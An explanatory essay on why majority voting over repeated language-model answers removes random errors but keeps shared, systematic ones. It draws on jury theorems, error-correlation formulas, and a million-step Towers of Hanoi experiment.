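# Voting over Repeated Subanswers When Errors Are Shared

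## Redundant subanswers, random error and systematic error

People often handle a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, answering those, and combining the results. Any of the small answers may be wrong, so a common safeguard is to ask each small question several times and keep the most common answer. Language models make this much faster, since a model may produce forty answers in minutes, while forty considered answers from people take days of paid work. The vote removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next but keeps those that most of the answers share, so on questions where shared mistakes dominate, it is less accurate than a single answer.

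### Splitting a question into a tree

In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected 2,780 short yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and had crowd workers write out the steps. One of the questions is whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. Answering it requires knowing what kind of battery the car uses, what that battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave gets that hot.

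A *decomposition tree* has the original question at its root and subquestions below it. Anyone who finds a subquestion too hard can split it again, and answers pass up the tree until they settle the original question. A *subanswer* is the answer to one subquestion or step in the tree, and later steps build on it.

Part of the interest in these trees comes from AI safety research. The non-profit Ought studied them under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment about what you could work out in 15 minutes if you could give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each also had 15 minutes and, in a further round, 100 assistants of their own. In the version Ought presented in a 2018 talk, a different person answers each subquestion and learns about the wider problem only from that question and the answers to their own subquestions.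 This isolation is deliberate because it forces people to make their reasoning explicit, but it also leaves a person who receives a wrong subanswer with little to check it against.

A language model can run the whole procedure by itself. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), the model writes a list of subquestions, answers those that don't depend on any other, puts these answers into the remaining subquestions, and repeats this until it signals that it has enough information to answer the original question. A final prompt gives it all the subquestions and subanswers, and it bases its answer on those.

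Someone who gets the Prius's battery type wrong can still correctly look up that battery's material and the material's melting point, so nothing in the later steps looks wrong. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a system that was asked to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. It should have looked up his father and then his father's mother, Margaret Montgomerie. Instead it looked up Hugh's mother. Its search model correctly found Anne Livingstone, the system then looked up her parents, and it finished with Helenor Hay. Repeating each lookup ten times would have changed nothing, because the search model answered every question correctly. A vote could only have helped at the step where the system chose what to look up, so it makes sense to count that choice as a subanswer too.

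*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) found that errors on a sub-problem often carried over when the model merged results into the parent problem, but that the system could recover from some of them. Without recovery, even a low error rate makes a long enough task likely to fail. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a model that gets 1% of its steps wrong should be expected to fail after about 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is about 37%.

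### Asking the same thing again

Engineers long ago used redundancy to solve this problem in communication and computer memory, where single bits are often lost or flipped. *Redundant subanswers* apply the same method to a decomposition tree. They are several answers to the same subquestion, which one can compare or put to a vote before any other part of the tree uses them.

The best-known form of the remedy for language models is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can reason differently each time it answers the same question. Self-consistency samples many lines of reasoning from one model, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. In the paper's example, a word problem about selling eggs, two of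 three samples reach $18 by different routes and the third makes a mistake, so the method returns $18. The method rests on their hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

A *majority* vote returns the answer that more than half of the answerers gave. A *plurality* vote returns the most frequent answer, even if its share is under half. If ten answers split four, three and three, the answer with four has a plurality, but no answer has a majority. Much of the literature uses "majority" for both rules, including Wang and colleagues, whose formula picks the most frequent answer whatever its share. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) is more careful, defining plurality voting without requiring an absolute majority and scoring a tie as a random draw among the tied candidates. The two rules give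 the same result on a two-way question with an odd number of votes.

When a question has many possible answers, predicting the result of a plurality vote requires knowing how the model's errors are distributed as well as how accurate it is. Suppose that a model finds the right answer only 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread over six values at 10% each, a plurality vote over many samples will return the right answer. If the other 60% all fall on one wrong value, the vote will return that value. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) centres its analysis on this difference between scattered and concentrated errors.

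### Two kinds of error

The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, is maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, which equals the total error minus the systematic error. A bathroom scale that shows a slightly different weight each morning has random error, and averaging a week of readings reduces it. If the scale also adds two kilograms every time, it has systematic error, and the average will still be about two kilograms too high after a year of readings.

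For questions and answers, the definitions use a single number, the *per-question success rate* p(x). This is the probability that one answer to question x is correct when the answerer and the method are fixed, for example the same model with the same wording and settings. It differs from question to question, so a model's score on a test is an average over many values of p(x). The *modal answer* is the answerer's most frequent answer to x.

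Suppose a question has two possible answers and a single answer is right with probability p(x) = 0.9. A wrong answer is then an accident of one attempt, and the next attempt will probably be right. A majority vote over three independent answers is right about 97% of the time. When p(x) = 0.1, the wrong answer is the more common one, and a vote of three lowers the chance of being right from 10% to just under 3%, because it usually overrules the occasional right answer.

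A *random error* is a mistake that varies between answers to the same question, so more answers tend to outvote it. A *systematic error* is a mistake that the answerer tends to repeat on the same question, so more answers add votes for it. A *wrong consensus* occurs when most or all of the answers agree on a wrong answer.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how often a plurality vote over K independent answers to a fixed question returns the modal answer. With two possible answers, this probability is at least 1 − e^(−Kγ²/2), where γ is the difference between the probabilities of the modal answer and the runner-up. The bound does not depend on which answer is correct. If p(x), the probability of a correct answer, is either 0.9 or 0.1, then γ = 0.8 and ten votes return the modal answer with probability at least 95.9%. When p(x) = 0.1, that answer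 is wrong, and more votes make the vote more likely to return it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) also measured the two components directly in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a model's error into bias, the tendency to pick one specific wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to pick inconsistently. They drew 320 answers from the OpenAI model o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the options instead of counting votes, which gives a more favourable result than voting would. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90%, averaging leaves it at 90%, but a large vote would pick that answer almost every time.

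The same distinction applies to human answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns procedures that split a question into a tree of subquestions and ask humans the ones at the leaves, which are not split further. Such a procedure can overcome random errors by sampling enough answers, but if humans are systematically wrong on a question, it has to ask different questions.

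So an error is systematic for a particular answerer and question, and changing either may change that. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that sets up the right equations for a word problem and then makes the same arithmetic slip in several attempts. More samples may not remove the slip, but running the calculation as a program does, provided the model translated the problem correctly. They call their matching of symptoms to remedies a hypothesis because one symptom can have several causes. At p(x) = 0.5, a slip would appear in all four of four samples by chance about one time in sixteen.

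### Ordinary questions and traps

Much of what follows uses an invented example, a large set of two-way questions. Eighty per cent are *ordinary*, and the answerer gets each of them right with probability p(x) = 0.95. The other 20% are *traps*, which have an attractive wrong answer, and for these p(x) = 0.1. For example, "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?" is a trap for people who know Sydney better than Canberra.

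The average accuracy of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. In a thousand questions, we expect 220 wrong answers, 40 on ordinary questions and 180 on traps. A second answerer with a success rate of 0.78 on every question would have the same expected score on a test that records one answer per question, even though all of its mistakes are random errors and more than four fifths of the first answerer's are systematic.

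### What different kinds of evidence can show

Finding out whether real answerers resemble the first or the second of these invented examples takes some proof but mostly measurement. A theorem shows what follows if its premises hold, but whether they hold is a separate question. Condorcet's theorem of 1785, the oldest of the jury theorems, assumes that voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which language models predict how individual citizens would vote, proves that repeated runs help when their errors are independent. In its experiments, though, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Such repetition would be harmless if the models were always right, but they made errors, and for the worst-served group of voters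 those errors were statistically indistinguishable between one run and five.

Controlled tasks allow researchers to check every step. Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, it takes just over a million moves, and the right move is known at each step. Their system used voting to choose every move and finished without an error, which shows that voting can work on a very long chain. But the puzzle came already divided into steps. The method also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step, a condition that the puzzle met but trap questions violate.

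Benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) show how often that condition fails on less tidy material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because identifying the best model requires the answer key and a multiple-choice format makes wrong answers more likely to match. These results apply to particular models and questions, and models change quickly.

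Studies of people are slower and more expensive, but they matter because many plans for supervising AI systems end in a human judgment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in this setting. Studies of people also need questions with known answers. A commenter on UK AISI's post objected that many of the questions one would want to put to people have no ground truth, so an error rate measured in a laboratory may be a poor guide to the cases of most concern.

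Trials that compare a changed procedure with a plain majority vote have to count the correct votes it makes wrong as well as the wrong votes it corrects. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered the same 150 questions with sixteen responses each, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. Where the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the sixteen responses in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect method of choosing among the existing responses would have left most of the wrong votes wrong. A method that generates new answers avoids this limit but may replace correct votes with incorrect ones.

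## What jury theorems say when votes are correlated

Anyone who asks a question several times and takes the majority answer is relying on a result that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. He showed that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and a very large one is almost certain to. Later authors dropped the assumption of independence. In some of their models the majority vote of a large jury is still almost certain to be right, and in others it is no more likely to be right than a single juror.

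### Condorcet's theorem

Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, which appeared in a journal in 2012, state the theorem for an odd number n of voters who choose between two options. Both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand. Every voter is right with the same probability p, which lies between 1/2 and 1, and the voters judge independently. The probability that the majority is right is then

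Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly h voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which the right voters form a majority.

Suppose each voter is independently right with probability p = 0.7. Three voters are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. That probability rises to about 0.92 with 11 voters and above 0.9999 with 101.

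Suppose n voters have voted and two more arrive. The new voters can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and they both vote for the other side. By the formula, they are p/(1 − p) times as likely to turn a wrong majority into a right one as to do the reverse. At p = 0.7 that ratio is 7 to 3, so each new pair makes the majority more likely to be right.

When each juror is right with probability p = 0.3, the ratio of p to 1 − p is 3 to 7, and each added pair of jurors makes a correct majority less likely. Three jurors reach the right verdict with probability 0.216 and eleven with probability 0.08. List (2002) notes in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that the probability converges to 0 as the jury grows. Peleg and Zamir point out that such jurors could still form an excellent jury if each voted against their own impression. But they would have to know that their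 impressions are wrong more often than right, which people usually don't know on a trap question.

List's main result illustrates how much Condorcet's conclusion depends on the independence assumption. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))^m, where m is the margin in votes. Given m, neither the size of the jury nor the proportion in the majority matters. A split of 507 to 493 is therefore better evidence than a unanimous vote of twelve, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. At p = 0.7, twelve votes to none give odds of about 26,000 to 1 that the verdict is right. Few people would trust twelve real jurors that far, because real jurors can all make the same mistake.

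### The variance of an average vote

If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, the average of n votes is the share of voters who are right. The majority is right when this share is above one half. How often that happens depends partly on the variance of the share, which measures how far it tends to be from its mean, p.

One vote has variance p(1 − p). Two votes with error correlation ρ have covariance ρp(1 − p), because a correlation is the covariance divided by the variance when both votes have the same variance. (Correlating the right votes gives the same ρ as correlating the wrong ones.) The variance of the sum of n votes consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and taking the average divides this total by n²:

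variance of the average = [n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) ρ p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0, the variance of the vote share is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead, because the number of covariance terms grows in proportion to n².

The *effective number of votes* expresses the same fact as a head count. The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

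m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.2, ten votes are equivalent to 3.6 independent votes, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. As n grows, the equivalent number of independent votes, m, approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.2 it stays below five however many votes are added.

The formula applies whatever makes the votes correlated. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) simulated voters who influence one another before they vote. When a few people had very many contacts, votes were more strongly correlated, the effective number of independent judgments was lower, and majorities were less accurate than when people mostly talked to their neighbours. Answerers who never see each other's answers avoid this source of correlation, but their votes can still be correlated for other reasons.

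### Why samples from one model are correlated

For a fixed question x, repeated samples from one language model are independent votes, because the model makes new random choices each time and no sample has access to another. Each sample is right with probability p(x), whether or not the others are right.

The correlation appears when the question varies. In the earlier invented set of ordinary questions (80%, with p(x) = 0.95) and traps (20%, with p(x) = 0.1), a single answer to a randomly drawn question is wrong with probability 0.22. If that answer is wrong, the question is a trap with probability 0.82, and a second answer to the same question is wrong with probability 0.75. The answers are correlated because both depend on how hard the question is, although the first has no influence on the second.

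Votes are *exchangeable* if every reordering of them is equally likely. Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no votes has this structure, behaving as though someone first drew a success rate at random from some distribution and then made each vote independently with that success rate. Peleg and Zamir credit Krishna Ladha with first applying this result to juries, in 1993. In their courtroom reading, the success rate depends on the public information about the case, such as the evidence and the witnesses. For samples from one model, the success rate is p(x), and the distribution describes how p(x) varies over the questions.

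Peleg and Zamir also derive the covariance of two exchangeable votes, which is exactly the variance of the success rate. The error correlation between two samples from one model is therefore

ρ = variance of p(x) / [p(1 − p)],

where p is now the average of p(x) over all questions. It is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every question, and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong. Software engineers use the same mathematics for separately written programs that fail on the same inputs.

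In the invented set, the variance of p(x) is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.78)² + 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.78)² = 0.1156, and p(1 − p) is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, so ρ is about 0.67. The effective number of votes therefore cannot exceed 1/0.67, or about 1.5. Even with unlimited samples, the average varies as much as the average of about 1.5 independent votes.

Peleg and Zamir's main theorem on exchangeable votes is that a growing majority becomes certain to be right if and only if the success rate is above 1/2 with probability 1. An average above 1/2 isn't enough, nor is a rate above 1/2 on most questions, because the majority stays wrong on questions with p(x) below 1/2 however many votes one adds. With two options, the accuracy of a very large vote therefore equals the share of questions on which p(x) is above 1/2, plus half of the share on which it is exactly 1/2.

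The table shows this calculation for the invented set, alongside the result from Condorcet's formula if we know only that the answerer is right 78% of the time and assume independent votes.

| Votes | Ordinary questions | Traps | Whole set | Condorcet's formula, p = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.028 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.801 | 0.926 |
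| 11 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.981 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first two extra votes. In a thousand questions, a large vote corrects the 40 expected mistakes on ordinary questions but adds 20 mistakes on traps, where a single answer would occasionally have been right. Accuracy peaks at five votes and then falls by a fraction of a percentage point, because further votes correct almost no more mistakes on ordinary questions but still add a few on traps. The last column is correct for the other invented answerer, whose success rate is 0.78 on every question. Two answers per question would be enough to tell the answerers apart, since the first gets both wrong far more often.

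### A limit when difficulty varies smoothly

Real questions do not fall into two neat groups. A common way to model a gradual range of difficulty gives each vote a hidden score that is partly shared with the other votes on the same question:

Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ.

Here U is the same for all votes on a question, and ξ is separate noise for each vote. Both follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The *latent correlation* r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the hidden scores of two votes. A vote is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. For a single vote to have error rate e, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

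A low value of U means a hard question. Once U is fixed, the votes are independent, and since ξ is as likely to be positive as negative, more than half of them err exactly when √r × U is below Φ⁻¹(e). A very large majority therefore errs on the questions where U is below Φ⁻¹(e)/√r, and the share of such questions is

error of a very large vote = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√r).

For e = 0.2, Φ⁻¹(e) is −0.84. With r = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 0.12. No number of votes can bring the error below this floor, which is more than half the error of a single vote. The floor is 0.004 with r = 0.1 and 0.19 with r = 0.9.

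Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that this floor holds for the best possible way of combining the votes as well as for a majority. They assume that the two answers are equally likely to be true and that errors are equally likely in either case. If 70% of an unlimited number of votes are for "yes", then either the answer is "yes" and 30% of the votes are wrong, or the answer is "no" and 70% are wrong. The votes alone can't settle which is the case. High error rates are rarer than low ones in this model, so "yes" is the better guess, and the best possible rule makes the same mistakes as the majority.

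To test whether the model produces realistic errors, Turkmen and colleagues fitted it to twelve language models' answers to 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. They set the latent correlation for each pair of language models from how often the two erred together, generated artificial errors, and counted how many models erred at once on each question. The artificial counts closely matched the real ones. This is a fairly demanding check, because the fit used only pairs and the counts depend on all twelve models together. However, it covers errors shared across different models, so it does not establish that p(x) has the same smooth shape for repeated samples of one model.

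Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the same limit for majority voting and also study other rules. They prove that correlation raises the chance that a panel requiring unanimity approves something bad, and as r approaches 1, any panel of fixed size behaves like a single member. In the invented set of ordinary and trap questions, three samples are all wrong on 14.6% of questions, compared with 1.1% for three independent votes with the same average accuracy. The latent correlations Li and Hai measured between models from different families would leave 21% to 90% of a single vote's error in place at e = 0.2, if the simple one-factor model held for them.

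The latent correlation r, which describes the hidden scores, is easy to confuse with the error correlation ρ, which describes the visible mistakes. At e = 0.2, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.29. Someone who measured 0.29 and used it as r in the formula would get a floor of 0.06, about half the true one.

### Voters who see the same evidence

None of this explains why most votes on a question would be wrong. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) offers a reason that applies to most real juries, which is that jurors share evidence that can mislead them all. Suppose the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror hears about the hair and finds it persuasive, so a bigger jury would only contain more persuaded people.

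Their argument depends on the latest common cause of the votes. In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each juror's vote separately, as if every new juror brought a new piece of evidence. In a courtroom, the truth gives rise to one body of evidence, which shapes all the votes. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote for acquittal will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Condorcet's independence assumption rules out that inference, because under it the first ten votes don't help predict the eleventh once the truth is known.

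Dietrich and List therefore assume that the votes are independent given the evidence. They also redefine competence as a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth. They prove that, as the jury grows, the majority verdict converges to the ideal reading. The probability that the verdict is right converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

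Suppose that the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and that each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. One juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. A majority vote is right with probability 0.73 for three jurors and 0.84 for eleven, and no jury exceeds 0.90. In terms of p(x), the misleading cases are traps with a success rate of 0.3, and the rest are ordinary cases with a success rate of 0.7.

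The change is largest for unanimous juries. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a 12–0 vote to convict at p = 0.7 gave odds of guilt of about 26,000 to 1. If the evidence misleads one time in ten and guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, the same vote gives odds of about 9 to 1, or 90%. A unanimous jury of ten million would give the same odds. If the law requires 95% certainty for a conviction, no jury can convict under these assumptions, whatever its size.

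When the votes are samples from one model, everything the samples share plays the role of the jury's evidence, such as the wording of the prompt, any documents in it, and the model itself. More samples bring the vote closer to the answer that this shared material favours. A new source of information can change that answer, as a new witness can in court. Dietrich and List's theorem doesn't show how often the shared material is misleading, so that has to be measured.

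In older models, dependence slows the majority's approach to certainty of being right as voters are added, but does not prevent it, provided that the correlation is not too high. In the best known of these models, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgment. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) translates this model into standard terms and finds that, if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π².

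A small change in that correlation can have a large effect on the majority's accuracy. Suppose the voters and the leader are each right with probability 0.7. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and judging correctly, which has probability 0.7 × (1 − π). At π = 0.28 this is 0.504, so the majority is still right if there are enough voters, and its accuracy approaches 1. At π = 0.30 it is 0.49, so a very large majority is wrong whenever the leader is, and its accuracy falls to 0.70, the same as one voter's. Between these two cases, ρ rises only from 0.078 to 0.09. An opinion leader and a misleading body of evidence have the same mathematical effect. Either one limits the majority's accuracy once it pushes the voters' success rate on some questions below one half. Until then, it only increases the number of votes needed.

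### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, because a plurality vote converges on the most common answer. In the earlier example of a model that is right 40% of the time, three votes with ties broken at random raise the chance of the right answer to 0.47 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over six values, and lower it to 0.35 if they all fall on one. The success rate of a single vote is the same in both cases. If every question follows the same pattern, ρ is also the same, because it depends only on whether votes are right or wrong.

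Karge's paper includes a jury theorem for any number of options. Voters may differ in competence, as long as the right option is, on average, more likely than each rival to get a voter's support, by a margin of at least Δ. If the voters judge independently and there is no opinion leader, the probability that the right option wins is at least

1 − (m − 1) e^(−nΔ²/2),

where m is the number of options and n the number of voters. With five options, a margin of 0.3 and 100 voters, that is at least 0.956. Karge's own example adds a leader who is right half of the time and whom each voter copies one time in ten. The guaranteed minimum then drops to 0.48. The true probability may well be higher, since this is a lower bound, but the drop illustrates how quickly a guarantee weakens when even a modest influence is common to all voters.

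The rule for very large votes therefore also applies to plurality voting, with one change. The accuracy of a large plurality vote is the share of questions on which the modal answer is right.

### What a pairwise correlation leaves open

The error correlation compares two votes at a time, which makes it easy to measure, and the effective number of votes depends on nothing else. It would be convenient if these figures also determined how accurate a vote is. In 1992 Ladha proved that they at least give a guarantee. As Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state his theorem in *More, better or different?*, it needs only the average competence of the voters and the covariances between pairs. In a slightly rearranged form, the majority is right with probability at least

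d² / (d² + V),

where d is the amount by which the average competence exceeds 1/2 and V is the variance of the average vote. Positive correlation raises V and weakens the guarantee. Negative correlation does the opposite.

The guarantee holds, but it can be well below the majority's true accuracy. For eleven independent voters at p = 0.7, the guarantee is 0.68 and the true accuracy is 0.92. For an unlimited number of votes on the invented set of ordinary questions and traps, the guarantee is 0.40 and the true accuracy is 0.80. Arrhenius and Markström explain that the gap arises because the guarantee uses only correlations between pairs of voters, while a full description of correlated votes also needs the correlations among three or more voters.

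Two more invented sets of two-way questions show how much these can matter. In set A, the answerer is always right on half of the questions and right with probability 0.6 on the other half. In set B, the answerer is right with probability 0.9 on 80% of the questions and with probability 0.4 on the remaining 20%. Both sets have an average success rate of 0.8 and a variance of p(x) of 0.04, so ρ is 0.25 and the effective number of votes can't exceed four. With three votes, majority voting has an accuracy of 0.824 on set A and 0.848 on set B. As the number of votes grows without limit, accuracy approaches 1 on set A but 0.80 on set B, the same as for a single answer.

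The effective number of votes summarises how much the average vote varies, but accuracy depends on which side of one half the average falls. A ceiling of four effective votes therefore does not imply the accuracy of about four independent voters. At p = 0.8, Condorcet's formula gives 0.896 for three independent voters and 0.942 for five, and neither set's accuracy is close to that range. On set A, the success rate varies a lot from question to question but always stays above one half, so the variation does not limit accuracy once there are enough votes.

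According to Braha and de Aguiar, Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with the same competence and pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracies. He also worked out the best and worst accuracy possible for any given pair of values. When only the pairwise correlation has been measured, reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

There are also limits on what pairwise figures can rule out. *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Peleg and Zamir, 2008) proves that, for any kind of dependence, a majority can become certain to be right only if the average competence is at least 1/2 plus the limiting variance of the average vote. For sets A and B that threshold is 0.54. The answerer's average competence is well above it on both sets, but the majority becomes certain to be right only on set A. Certainty is guaranteed if the variance of the average vote goes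 to zero and the average competence stays clearly above 1/2. For repeated samples from one model, the variance goes to zero only if p(x) is the same on every question.

Predicting how voting will affect a given answerer's accuracy therefore requires estimating the distribution of p(x), and in particular how many questions have p(x) below one half. This takes many answers to each of many questions whose correct answers are known. Questions near one half are the hardest to classify as above or below it, since an answerer with p(x) = 0.55 will still be wrong in most of eleven attempts more than a third of the time. They also matter least for a vote over few attempts, which changes accuracy only slightly when p(x) is close to one half.

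Correlation can also help a vote if it is negative. Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case in which chance decides which voters are right, but exactly a bare majority of them always is. With eleven voters, six are right every time, so the majority never errs even though each voter is right only about 55% of the time. Separate samples from one model cannot be negatively correlated, because their correlation is a variance divided by a positive number. Negative correlation requires answerers that differ or later answers that depend on earlier ones.

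## Voting on every step of a long task

Voting requires a success rate p(x) above one half, which nobody can check on most tasks. For some puzzles, a short program can compute the right answer to every step, so the check is possible. Two experiments used such puzzles to test voting on long chains of steps, where a single wrong step ruins the result. One completed more than a million steps without an error. In the other, voting failed in all 50 attempts at a 195-step chain because the model kept making the same mistakes at a few steps.

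### A million moves without an error

Towers of Hanoi starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty disks. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution in one response succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

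MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, makes separate model calls for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the last move, the current position of all the disks and a complete strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, returns a move and the resulting position, and the calls for the next move start from that position. No call receives the reasoning of earlier calls.

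At each step the system samples answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same, so that a right answer with probability p competes with a single rival with probability 1 − p. If p is above one half, the right answer is the likely winner, with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This restates List's result about margins. Lead-by-k voting stops as soon as the margin reaches k, so the odds that the winning answer is correct are the same at every step with the same p. Easy steps end after k votes, and only disputed steps use more.

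At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds are about a billion to one. A chain of a million such steps therefore fails about once in a thousand attempts, and succeeds 99.9% of the time. Each additional vote in the required lead divides the chance of an error at a step by 999, so one more vote is enough for a task 999 times as long. This is why k need grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For s steps and a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient k is

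k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For a 95% chance of success at p = 0.999, this gives k = 3 for a million steps and k = 4 for a billion. At p = 0.9, a million steps require k = 8. The expected number of calls per step is about k/(2p − 1), which for a million steps is just over 3 at p = 0.999 and 10 at p = 0.9.

Very small steps work best in this calculation, because two answers support each other only if they match exactly, and a response covering many moves is less likely to be right throughout. If each call made m moves, the expected cost would rise by a factor of roughly 1/p^(m − 1). At p = 0.999, that factor is 2.7 for a thousand moves per call and about 22,000 for ten thousand.

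Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random steps and chose gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3 because, among the commercial models, it had the lowest projected cost for a 95% chance of success. In the one full run they report, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps ended after three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially as voting continued.

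Accurate votes would not have been enough if information had been lost between steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing work among several model calls, shows that a million-step chain needs both the vote's failure rate and the loss at each handoff to be around one in a million or lower. If every handoff reduced the chance of success by one part in 100,000, a million handoffs would cap it at e^(−10), or about 0.005%, even if every vote were correct. In Towers of Hanoi, handoffs can be nearly lossless because a short list describes the entire position.

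### Signs of shared error in the million-step run

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. They took this as a sign that the errors were sufficiently independent.

Finding no double errors in a sample of 10,000 steps is weak evidence about rare bad steps. If errors were independent, we would expect only 0.01 double errors in the sample at an error rate of about one in a thousand, so finding none is unsurprising. But the result is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3 double errors per 10,000 steps, which would be more than 300 in the full puzzle. Any particular step had less than a 1% chance of being sampled.

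The full run provided a sample a hundred times larger. If all steps had the same error rate and the errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps. They counted many more when they accepted long responses and used a program that repaired badly formatted answers. So p(x) varied even across this puzzle's steps, which are about as uniform as steps can be, and that variation is enough to correlate the errors.

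Step 10,241 needed 18 votes before one answer led by three. The third peg held disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top, and the prompt listed the disks from bottom to top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, which was alone on the middle peg. In the wrong responses, the model mistook disk 14, the first in the list, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

The format of the answers probably helped here. After the same illegal move, some responses wrote disk 13 at the front of the list and others wrote it at the end. The voting rule compares the move and the new position together, so it counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes. Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples and confirmed that the right answer kept pulling ahead. They found no apparent reason why this step and a few others had much higher error rates than the rest.

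### Discarding suspect answers

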